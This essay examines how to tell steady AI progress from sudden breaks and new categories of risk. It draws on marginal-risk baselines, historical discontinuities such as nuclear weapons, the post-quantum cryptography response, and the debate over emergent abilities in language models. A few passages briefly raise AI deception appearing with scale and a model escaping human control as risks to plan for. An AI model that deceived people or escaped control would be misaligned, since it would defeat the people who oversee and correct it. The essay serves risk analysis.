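# Trends and qualitative breaks in artificial intelligence: telling faster progress from new categories of risk

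## What counts as a trend, a break and a new category of risk

Most forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) extrapolate from trends. A forecaster takes some measure of what AI systems can do, works out how fast it has changed, and assumes it will keep changing at that rate. Governments and AI companies plan in a similar way, setting deadlines, defences and rules to suit the dangers they know and the pace they expect. But some people argue that certain developments create a kind of danger that did not exist before. The standard example is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, though people dispute the definition.

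Officials who read of a striking AI result have to decide whether existing plans still hold, as officials in the United States and Britain did at the end of 2026. On November 30, the AI company Anthropic published four papers presenting results that an internal version of its model Claude had found about lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points that underlie the newest encryption standards. The main result was an algorithm for quantum computers that solves some of the underlying lattice problems faster than any earlier method, once the problems are large enough. The problems in real use are far smaller. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that at those sizes the new method would need far more computing power than the best older attacks, which are themselves impractical.

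The United States already had a schedule for moving federal systems to quantum-resistant encryption. The most valuable systems were to switch by the end of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for digital signatures, and the rest by 2035. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that on December 3 NIST, the US standards agency, reaffirmed its new standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old ones, but has not yet given dates. The plan to adopt the new standards is unchanged, although the US deadlines may move. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not change its guidance.

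Official statements that week were harder to interpret. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the US National Security Agency called the AI companies' discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a joint statement with two other agencies, it found no "immediate and widespread threat". The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) adds that the agencies expected such abilities to reach criminals and foreign adversaries. The two phrases are compatible, since a danger can be significant before it is immediate or widespread. But a planner can't tell from either phrase whether anything has broken, or in what sense.

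### Three senses of "break"

A break in rate is progress that departs clearly from the past trend, either as a single jump or a lasting change of slope. A new ability is something that no earlier system could do reliably enough to be useful. A new category of risk is a danger that existing defences, rules or past experience do not cover, rather than an increase in a danger they do cover.

Any one of these can be true without the others. A graph of test scores can show a break in rate but not a new category of risk, which depends on who can now do harm and what stands in their way. New abilities often arrive when expected. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of April 2025 that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI expected its models to gain this new ability through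 "current trends of rapidly increasing capability", without a break in the trend.

Steady progress can also end in a new category of risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces how people make fake sexual images of others without their consent. They first used Photoshop, then face-swapping software (one Telegram bot produced more than 100,000 such images of women), then image models that an amateur can tune to depict a particular person. Each step was modest, but by the last, the software ran on a phone and nobody could recall it, so restricting access to it no longer worked as a defence.

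Conversely, a jump in capability can leave the danger unchanged. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview improved on what had been the best known attack since 2013 on a weakened form of AES-128, a very widely used cipher. The attack works on seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling and needs 2<sup>105</sup> messages chosen by the attacker, more than anyone could obtain. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out that the attack affects no system in use.

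| | Known risk | New category of risk |
|---|---|---|
| **On trend** | Language models write steadily better phishing emails, which existing mail filters can still catch. | Image tools improve step by step until amateurs can make sexual images of a chosen person. |
| **Off trend** | An AI model beats a 13-year-old record against a weakened cipher, and the full cipher stands. | The first nuclear weapons multiply explosive power at a stroke, and no defence or treaty covers them. |

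People can reasonably disagree about which column a risk belongs in. Someone who looks only at the harm would put the fake images under "known risk", because victims suffered the same harm in the Photoshop era, but someone who looks at the defences would not.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk with a technology minus the baseline risk from what people could already do without it. Writing at the request of California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to base their reasoning on marginal risk. They proposed comparing a technology's risks with those that society already accepts from earlier technologies, such as search engines.

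The subtraction has to be in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Choosing what to subtract is harder. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four baselines in use: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at some past date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The same system can look dangerous when compared with the first two baselines but harmless when compared with the last two.

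Suppose, for example, that the yearly chance of some disaster is 1% without AI, each of ten successive models raises it by 0.2 percentage points, and a regulator tolerates an increase of 0.5 points. Every model passes if the regulator compares it with its predecessor, but the third and all later models fail if the comparison is with the world without AI. By the tenth model, the yearly chance has tripled to 3%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which kind of baseline they refer to.

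The most troubling baseline is competitors' models. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, and at least six referred to risk relative to competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI allowed themselves to relax safeguards if a rival released a comparably able model with weaker ones. Meta counted a model as critical only if the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would count as critical. Williams and colleagues found it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had killed more people. They also noted that some risks add up. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second like it could double the total risk.

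The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects more bluntly, calling marginal risk an excuse to go on building dangerous systems and comparing AI developers to a laboratory that runs a 1% monthly risk of starting a pandemic. The objection is fair if the baseline includes everybody else's recklessness, but much weaker if the baseline is fixed, for example at the technology of 2023, because that recklessness then counts towards the total.

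Older industries often avoid the problem by setting absolute limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the British nuclear industry, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers have mostly lacked the data for such figures, because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. The difference in risk between two situations is easier to estimate than the total risk in either.

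Some AI risks have no earlier baseline to subtract from the total. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* separates cyberattacks, where AI worsens an existing risk, from rogue AI scenarios, where it creates a new one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from historical frequencies in a world without language models, and acknowledges that loss of control has no such baseline. When there was no earlier risk, the marginal risk is the whole risk, and the standard method doesn't work because there is no record from which to estimate it. A missing baseline is therefore a fairly good sign of a new category of risk.

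### Five tests

Five questions help to sort a particular case.

1. Did it arrive far earlier than the trend predicted?
2. Could the same outcome be had before, at that scale and cost and by that actor?
3. Has a human whose labour or consent limited the harm become unnecessary?
4. Is the harm much larger, or impossible to reverse?
5. Do existing laws and defences still work?

Timing, which bears only on a break in rate, is the easiest to quantify. If a measure doubles every *d* months and a new system scores *k* times the trend's forecast for that date, the system is *d* × log<sub>2</sub> *k* months early. For example, a system that scores four times the forecast on a measure that doubles every six months is a year early. Whether a year is "far" depends on how widely earlier results scattered around the trend line. A false alarm means rushing a costly programme because of one outlier or a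 measure that somebody picked after seeing it jump, while a missed break means keeping to a 2035 deadline for a danger that arrives in 2030.

The test for a new ability is to compare an outcome with what people could do before. Marginal risk applies the same comparison to harm, measuring the risk a technology adds to what existing tools already allow. A planner who skips the comparison may restrict a useful language model for reciting facts about pathogens that are also on Wikipedia. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a risk because the harm was already possible, without asking who could cause it and what resources they needed. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues examined two risks from open models, which anyone can download and run. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers had long had good tools. They judged the added risk from fake sexual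 images to be considerable, because people without skill could now make them. The judgement on software flaws depended on their stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not shift the balance towards attackers, so it needs to be reviewed with each stronger model.

The need for human labour and consent limits some kinds of harm. A campaign of break-ins needs skilled hackers, who are scarce and expensive. A massacre needs people willing to carry it out, and some people refuse. Nobody designed these limits or lists them as safeguards, so the danger of missing a break is that they can vanish unnoticed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found this gap in the standard methods for quantifying cyber risk, which assume human attackers with fairly stable habits and don't account for an AI system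 that attacks on its own. False alarms occur when an analysis assumes one human bottleneck is gone but overlooks another that remains. Kapoor and colleagues suggested that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack and that later steps may present stronger barriers, in which case money spent on guarding information would be misdirected.

Size alone is weak evidence of a new category of risk, since fraud that doubles in volume is still fraud. It is stronger evidence when the harm exceeds people's ability to recover. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to consider whether a risk could materialise faster than mitigations, and whether the damage would be hard or impossible to undo. Theft of encrypted data is a clear example of irreversible harm, because spies can copy the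 data today and read it years later, when they have the means to decrypt it. Similarly, a person whose fingerprint leaks cannot get a new one. Jackson and colleagues point to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit certain risks outright instead of managing them. It makes sense to accept more false alarms on this test than on the others, because governments can lift a mistaken prohibition, even though it forfeits real benefits, but cannot reverse this kind of harm.

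The question of whether existing laws and defences still work comes closest to the definition of a new category of risk. In the encryption case they did, partly because cryptographers expect algorithms to become obsolete and prepare to replace them (Knodel, 2026, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*). Wrongly declaring a defence broken can still do harm. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" before the papers came out. The review panel had the more concrete concern that organisations alarmed into putting off the new standards would keep relying on older systems, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.

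Wrongly concluding that it still holds leaves them exposed, and the check covers only the threats on its list. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework, which considers both existing defences and the ease of building new ones, does not account for "unknown unknowns". The engineering methods that AI risk analysts have borrowed from nuclear power and aerospace have the same weakness. Jackson and colleagues note that these methods assume engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail, which is reasonable for a reactor but doubtful for a general-purpose AI system operating in the open world.

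## Nuclear weapons and the historical record of sudden jumps

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a technology that broke from its past trend and created a new category of risk at the same time. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, included them in a long search for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Its researchers wanted to know how often such jumps happen, because if they were rare elsewhere, forecasters would need a special reason to expect one in AI.

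### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures jumps in years of past progress. Under its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a researcher takes the history of some measure, judges whether it has grown by a steady amount or a steady percentage, and works out the average rate. The size of a jump is the number of years that progress at the old rate would have needed to reach the new value, minus the years that actually passed. For example, if a measure had been gaining two units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in that time, so the jump is 95 years.

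For explosives, the measure is the weight of TNT that would do the work of one kilogram of the explosive. Gunpowder, the earliest entry at around the year 800, scores about 0.5. The best explosive before the atomic bomb was hexanitrobenzene, which scores 1.85 and enters the data in 1942. Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, scores about 4,500. The calculation has three steps:

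- From 0.5 to 1.85 is a factor of 3.7, or 1.89 doublings, in 1,142 years. The old trend therefore doubled about once every 605 years.
- From 1.85 to 4,500 is a factor of about 2,430, or 11.25 doublings.
- At 605 years each, 11.25 doublings take about 6,800 years. Only three years had passed.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) puts the bomb roughly seven thousand years ahead of the earlier trend. That number means little because it depends on the curve. A straight line through the same two early points rises by about 0.0012 a year and would put the bomb 3.8 million years early, while an exponential curve that leaves out gunpowder still gives more than three thousand years. But no plausible curve through the earlier explosives comes near 4,500. The comparison also slightly understates the bomb's advantage, since its weight includes the casing and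 machinery while the older figures are for the explosive alone.

### Power per kilogram and power per dollar

The jump disappears when explosive power is measured per dollar. AI Impacts estimated that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, in 2014 dollars. Building one more bomb like Fat Man cost about $335 million, or $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the nine bombs the United States had built by mid-1946 raises the figure to $111,000 a ton. It is unclear whether the first atomic bombs were any improvement over TNT by this measure.

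This evidence is weak. The cost of a single bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission what his bomb had cost, and the pilot answered about $25 million. The TNT price leaves out everything else that goes into a conventional bomb. AI Impacts also found no long run of earlier prices, so there was no trend to compare the bomb against.

The price soon fell, too. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), an early study of what the bomb meant for war and diplomacy, reported physicist Robert Oppenheimer's estimate that the existing plants could make bombs for about $1 million each. With AI Impacts' adjustment for inflation, that is about $670 per ton of TNT equivalent, a sixteenth of the price of TNT. Most of the wartime money had gone into factories, which kept producing. So explosive power per kilogram jumped in 1945. Explosive power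 per dollar probably did not jump then, but it improved steeply afterwards.

### Ten large jumps in 37 trends

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) covers 37 technological trends and identifies ten events, including nuclear weapons, that put some measure more than a century ahead of a clear trend. Another five events put a measure ten to a hundred years ahead. A further 48 departed from the researchers' best guess by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse for the departure to be clearly remarkable.

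Few of the ten large jumps changed the dangers that people faced. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, putting it some 400 years ahead of trend. It lost money for years. Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles into the air, 227 years ahead of trend, but it carried a small payload and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead of trend for a short message. However, it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages over about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after a month. The list also includes an Egyptian pyramid, a bridge in New York and a ceramic superconductor. Penicillin, by contrast, produced no jump in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast.

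Some of the jumps were predictable. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but none could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic without stopping. The first one that could was about four times as fast as the best liner, so years of gradual improvement appeared in the transatlantic record all at once. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957. An unpowered missile has to travel at several thousand miles an hour to cross an ocean, so the first one to do it was bound to beat the record set by aircraft by a wide margin. It cut the time needed to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. As Grace notes, anyone who had followed the speed of rockets, instead of the record for crossing the ocean, could have predicted this.

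We can't use the study to estimate how often jumps happen in technology in general, because its researchers went looking for them. They collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They found at least one large, clear jump in 32% of the trends, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls its figures a loose upper bound. The data are also rough. The main page counts 38 trends, while Grace's opening count is 37, and one researcher judged whether each trend was clear enough to count. Grace expected many details to change with more work, but would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

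The assumed shape of the trend can matter even more than the data. If ships had been growing by a steady percentage, the *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of the trend. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster and faster, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them much easier to find in slow fields than in fast ones. Explosives doubled in power every 605 years, so a new explosive only 12% better than the last would have counted as a century of progress. For a measure that doubles every six months, as some in AI have, a ten-year jump means a millionfold improvement. AI Impacts checked two AI trends and found no ten-year jump in either. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system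 that helped start the current era of AI, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, but a few years' progress can be a very big change in a field as fast as AI.

The method also can't detect the first thing of its kind, because it needs at least two earlier data points, so it excludes many new abilities by design. AI Impacts defends this exclusion in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The essay argues that any first that mattered would also change some broader measure that people were already tracking, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This is plausible for economic value but less convincing for danger, because hardly anyone tracks harms that have never happened.

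### A new kind of danger or a bigger bomb

On the night of 9 March 1945, almost 300 American bombers dropped incendiaries on Tokyo. The raid burned about 16 square miles of the city and killed around 100,000 people. Five months later, the Hiroshima bomb completely destroyed about four square miles. Anyone who compared the ruins could reasonably conclude that the atomic bomb was a more convenient way of doing what air forces already did. Some US Army Air Forces officers told the press that two days of routine bombing would have had the same effect on Hiroshima.

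Bernard Brodie, the Yale strategist who edited *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), conceded in one of his chapters, *Implications for Military Policy*, that TNT and incendiaries could destroy a city just as effectively as an atomic bomb. But he thought the right comparison was how much the same aircraft could destroy in the same time. Destroying Hiroshima with ordinary bombs would have taken at least 500 flights, while 500 aircraft loaded with atomic bombs could destroy 500 such cities. The essential change, he wrote, was that the bomb would "concentrate the violence in terms of time".

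Brodie's best argument was that a defence good enough against conventional bombs would not be good enough against atomic bombs. Cities had survived bombing because defenders stopped some of the attackers and the city absorbed the rest. London kept functioning after about 2,300 German V-1 flying bombs hit it in eighty days. On the defenders' best day, 28 August 1944, they shot down 97 of the 101 V-1s that approached England, or 96%. Brodie pointed out that if the four that reached London had carried atomic bombs, the survivors would not have considered that a good record.

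Distance had also been a defence. A bomber needed fuel for the return journey and enough bombs to justify the trip, which cut its useful range to less than a quarter of the distance it could fly. A military planner could accept losing the aircraft and its crew to deliver an atomic bomb, so the flight could be one-way. In November 1945 an American B-29 flew about 8,200 miles nonstop from Guam to Washington. Brodie concluded that the distance between the United States and the Soviet Union no longer protected either country from atomic attack.

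Admiral Chester Nimitz had reassured Americans that people had found a counter to every weapon so far. Brodie replied that most of these counters had only weakened the weapon. Submarines sank more than 23 million tons of shipping in the Second World War, despite the sound detectors and depth charges that the British had thought were a complete counter. A partial counter is enough only when a country can survive the attacks that get through. Brodie concluded, in a passage later strategists often quoted, that armed forces had existed chiefly to win wars and must now exist chiefly to avert them.

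P. M. S. Blackett disagreed in *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy*, published in 1948, the year he won the Nobel Prize in physics. He had also pioneered operational research, the scientific study of military operations. The Spectator's *Russia and the Bomb* (1948) summarised the book as arguing that atomic bombs were not an altogether different order of weapon and so did not need a drastically new political treatment. Blackett believed it would take thousands of them to decide a war with the Soviet Union.

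Some of the physics supported him. The radius that a bomb destroys grows only with the cube root of its energy, because much of the blast goes into the air or into ground that is already destroyed. A single bomb of 20,000 tons of TNT therefore flattens about as much ground as 740 tons in one-ton bombs. The British Mission to Japan, which surveyed the damage, judged the blast effects somewhat smaller than it would have expected from 20,000 tons, particularly at Hiroshima. By area destroyed, a kilogram of Fat Man was equivalent to about 170 kilograms of TNT, compared with 4,500 by energy. That is still thousands of years ahead of the old trend, but it makes "thousands of bombs" a less eccentric estimate.

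Critics attacked Blackett's evidence. He had relied heavily on the official American survey of wartime bombing, and Torrey, a magazine editor who had worked on part of that survey, argued in a letter to *Physics Today* that it could support quite different conclusions. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's former scientific adviser, also challenged the book, according to *The Atomic Bomb in War*, a newspaper report of December 1948.

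The answer depends on the measure, as it did with price.

| Measure | Conventional weapons | Atomic bomb, 1945–46 | Jump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNT equivalent per kilogram | 1.85 | about 4,500 | Yes |
| Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars | $10,500 | $16,800 to $111,000 | No |
| Area destroyed in one attack | about 16 square miles (Tokyo) | about 4 square miles (Hiroshima) | No |
| Flights needed to destroy Hiroshima | at least 500 | 1 | Yes |
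| Hits that a great city can absorb | about 2,300 in eighty days (London) | fewer than ten | Yes |

The last row comes closest to describing a new category of risk, and Brodie was right on that row. He and Blackett disagreed less about the numbers than about the conclusion. Brodie thought that a great power could have 5,000 bombs after ten or fifteen years of production. With that many, it could defeat even an enemy whose defeat required thousands of bombs. The United States passed 5,000 warheads in the late 1950s, roughly when he expected. Arms Control Wonk (2014), a blog on nuclear policy, acknowledges that Brodie got some predictions wrong but considers him more prescient about the nuclear future than anyone else.

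The new category of risk therefore arrived later than the break in rate. Explosive power per kilogram jumped in the summer of 1945, when one country had a handful of bombs and no other country could retaliate with its own. The danger that Brodie described, in which even the winner of a war would suffer more destruction than any defeated nation in history, required at least two sides to have large stockpiles. Blackett described the world of 1948 fairly well, but he mistakenly treated the size of the stockpile as a lasting feature of the weapon, when it was growing every year.

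Others saw the change early. *Nuclear Weapon Risks Briefing* (2025) quotes the physicist Niels Bohr, who told a friend in 1948 that they were in "an entirely new situation that cannot be resolved by war". Bohr had no more data than Blackett, but he was thinking about what would follow if every great power had the bomb.

### A starting assumption for AI

The historical record can't by itself show how likely a large jump in AI is. Across the trends that AI Impacts studied, large and clear jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, but they made up 1.4% of new data points. For a measure of AI with ten new records a year, the second rate would mean about a 13% chance of a large jump each year, over a hundred times the first. Neither rate is a good estimate for AI, because the definition of "large" makes little sense for a measure that doubles in months.

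Grace and Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, have both defended the view that progress is continuous. Their best argument is economic. AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the gun would also be much more expensive, so value for money would hardly change. The atomic bomb fits this pattern fairly well, since explosive power jumped hugely per kilogram but not per dollar.

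Christiano applied a similar argument to AI in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds a system that transforms the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that changes it slightly less, because many people are trying and even the worse system would be valuable. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. This growth would be continuous but still fast, since doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown.

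Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the risks of superhuman AI since the early 2000s, expects progress to be more abrupt. One of his main arguments draws on human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in design, yet only humans have worked out how to reach the Moon, so a modest change in the brain produced an enormous change in ability. AI Impacts replies that evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, not for science or engineering, so nothing was pushing those abilities up gradually, whereas AI companies work on useful abilities directly. It adds that people may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets them share discoveries. Both replies are reasonable, though the first assumes that companies know which abilities will matter.

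Yudkowsky has also compared AI to a nuclear reactor. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each splitting atom sets off slightly less than one more on average, but grows exponentially once the average passes one. AI that helps improve AI might cross a similar threshold, where a small, smooth change in its ability has a sudden effect. AI Impacts was not persuaded, because feedback loops are common and very few come to dominate the world. It also doubts that the chain reaction explains the jump in 1945, which it attributes to the far greater energy that nuclear reactions release. The feedback loop in AI now has to be measured rather than imagined, and a later section discusses the evidence.

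His most useful objection appears in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares. It argues that people can often successfully extend a steady line on a graph by a year or two, but that the graph doesn't show what they usually want to know, which is what will happen in the world when the line reaches a certain height. The nuclear case supports this. A perfect forecast of the number of warheads in 1960 would not have shown that the purpose of armies had changed. Brodie reached that conclusion by asking what a city could survive.

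Christiano and Yudkowsky found one forecast on which they disagreed. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave about 8%. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores. This is evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but only by a factor of about two. Progress was faster than either of them thought likely, but there was no obvious jump, since a Google system had reached the silver standard a year earlier.

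For a measure with a long and steady history, it makes sense to assume the trend will continue for another year or two, and to change that assumption quickly after a clear break. Grace found that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking, but if it holds, a jump is a sign of more fast progress to come and should not be dismissed as an outlier.

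Understanding how a technology works can also help people foresee jumps that they couldn't predict from a trend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, contrasts extrapolating from what AI can already do with reasoning from first principles, such as what the human brain achieves with its resources and how much training data exists for a task. In 1938, the atomic bomb could not have been predicted from a graph of explosive power. The discovery that made it possible had been made by the time war broke out in 1939, and according to Brodie and colleagues, scientists agreed long before a bomb existed that one could be built.

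## Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in language models

Large language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in large amounts of text. Their average prediction error, called the loss, falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computation for training. In the early 2020s, researchers noticed that scores on particular tasks often did not follow that curve. Several models of increasing size would fail a test completely, and then a larger one would pass a good part of it. Some people thought this meant dangerous abilities could arrive without warning, while others suspected a measurement error. The dispute still affects how people interpret sudden jumps in scores, which can come from a change in the model's abilities or from the way the test is scored.

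### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Models typically scored no better than guessing up to a certain size, above which scores rose steeply. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples and concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

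One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero, then jumped when training reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, in a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns during training). Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped similarly at about 10<sup>23</sup> calculations and 68 billion parameters.

Another example was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the basic design was at fault and suggested trying one that reads text in both directions. Google later beat chance with PaLM, a model of the same basic design with 540 billion parameters, trained using about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Scores had stayed flat until then because the models were too small.

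The model size at which an ability appears can vary. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice as large had not, possibly because Google had used better training data. A rule that applies only to models above a certain size can therefore fail to cover later, more efficient models that acquire the same ability at a smaller size. Wei and colleagues warned that risks such as deception might emerge in the same way as arithmetic had.

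### All-or-nothing scoring

The best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), argued that many of the jumps came from tests that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer.

Gradual improvement can look dramatic when a test counts only fully correct answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability *p*, which rises smoothly as models grow. Its score on answers of *L* tokens is then about *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. If the loss per token falls from 0.5 to 0.1, *p* rises from 61% to 90%, and the score on five-token answers rises from 8% to 61%. The average number of wrong tokens per answer changes more gradually, from about two to about 0.5.

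Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier. On six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that the loss had been improving while the scores were still near chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. On a question with two options, a model gets no credit for raising the probability it gives the right one from 20% to 49%, but gets full marks at 51%.

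"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that all-or-nothing scoring and small tests can make gradual improvement look sudden. The paper tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Rescoring the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct them turned the jump into a smooth improvement. With all-or-nothing scoring but many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They had seemed to score zero because earlier tests had too few questions to detect a rare success.

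Schaeffer and colleagues also surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors. At most 5 of its 39 scoring methods showed signs of emergence, and two methods, multiple choice and exact match, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that a researcher had listed by hand. That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because these are two of the most common ways to score any test. LaMDA's jumps on some multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they scored the probabilities it gave to each option, which is more persuasive evidence.

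Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and rebuilt small photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the photographs rebuilt within a strict error limit, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect by requiring other networks to identify several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake.

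These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created all of them, and Schaeffer and colleagues said explicitly that they were not ruling out emergent abilities. A publicity article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, was less careful, suggesting that people could "perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

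### Thirty-two steps in a row

The same arithmetic applies to any task with many steps. A simulated network attack discussed in a later section, for example, has 32. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing the task is *p*<sup>32</sup>.

| Success rate at each step | Average steps right, out of 32 | Chance of getting all 32 right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25.6 | 0.08% |
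| 90% | 28.8 | 3% |
| 95% | 30.4 | 19% |
| 98% | 31.4 | 52% |
| 99% | 31.7 | 72% |

When a model's accuracy on each step of a long task rises from 90% to 99%, the average number of correct steps rises by a tenth, but the chance of finishing the task without an error rises more than twentyfold. Someone who tracked only finished attempts would see almost no progress for a long time and then an apparent breakthrough.

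Running more attempts worked for arithmetic but can be too expensive here. A model that completes each step 80% of the time finishes the whole task about once in 1,260 attempts. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so a tester would spend around $4 million to $6 million to see one success.

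The formula also gives the length of task a model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model with success rate *p* at each step has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. That is 34 steps at 98%, 69 at 99% and 138 at 99.5%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. On a test of short questions, going from 99% to 99.5% looks like progress is running out.

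Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote. One reason is that a mistake can lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet among models that answered without first reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new errors, and larger models were no more resistant. For such models, *p*<sup>32</sup> overestimates the chance of getting 32 steps right in a row if *p* is measured on the first step.

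Models that reason before they answer largely avoided this problem. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps of the task in one go, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, failed at four steps.

A model that notices and fixes its own errors does much better than the formula suggests. If it gets 10% of steps wrong on the first try and corrects none of them, it has a 3% chance of finishing 32 steps. If it fixes nine in ten of those errors before moving on, its success rate per step rises to 99% and its chance of finishing rises to 72%, even though its first-try accuracy hasn't changed. Developers can also build checking into the software around a model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes splitting a task into the smallest possible steps, which lowers the error rate at each step and makes mistakes easier to contain.

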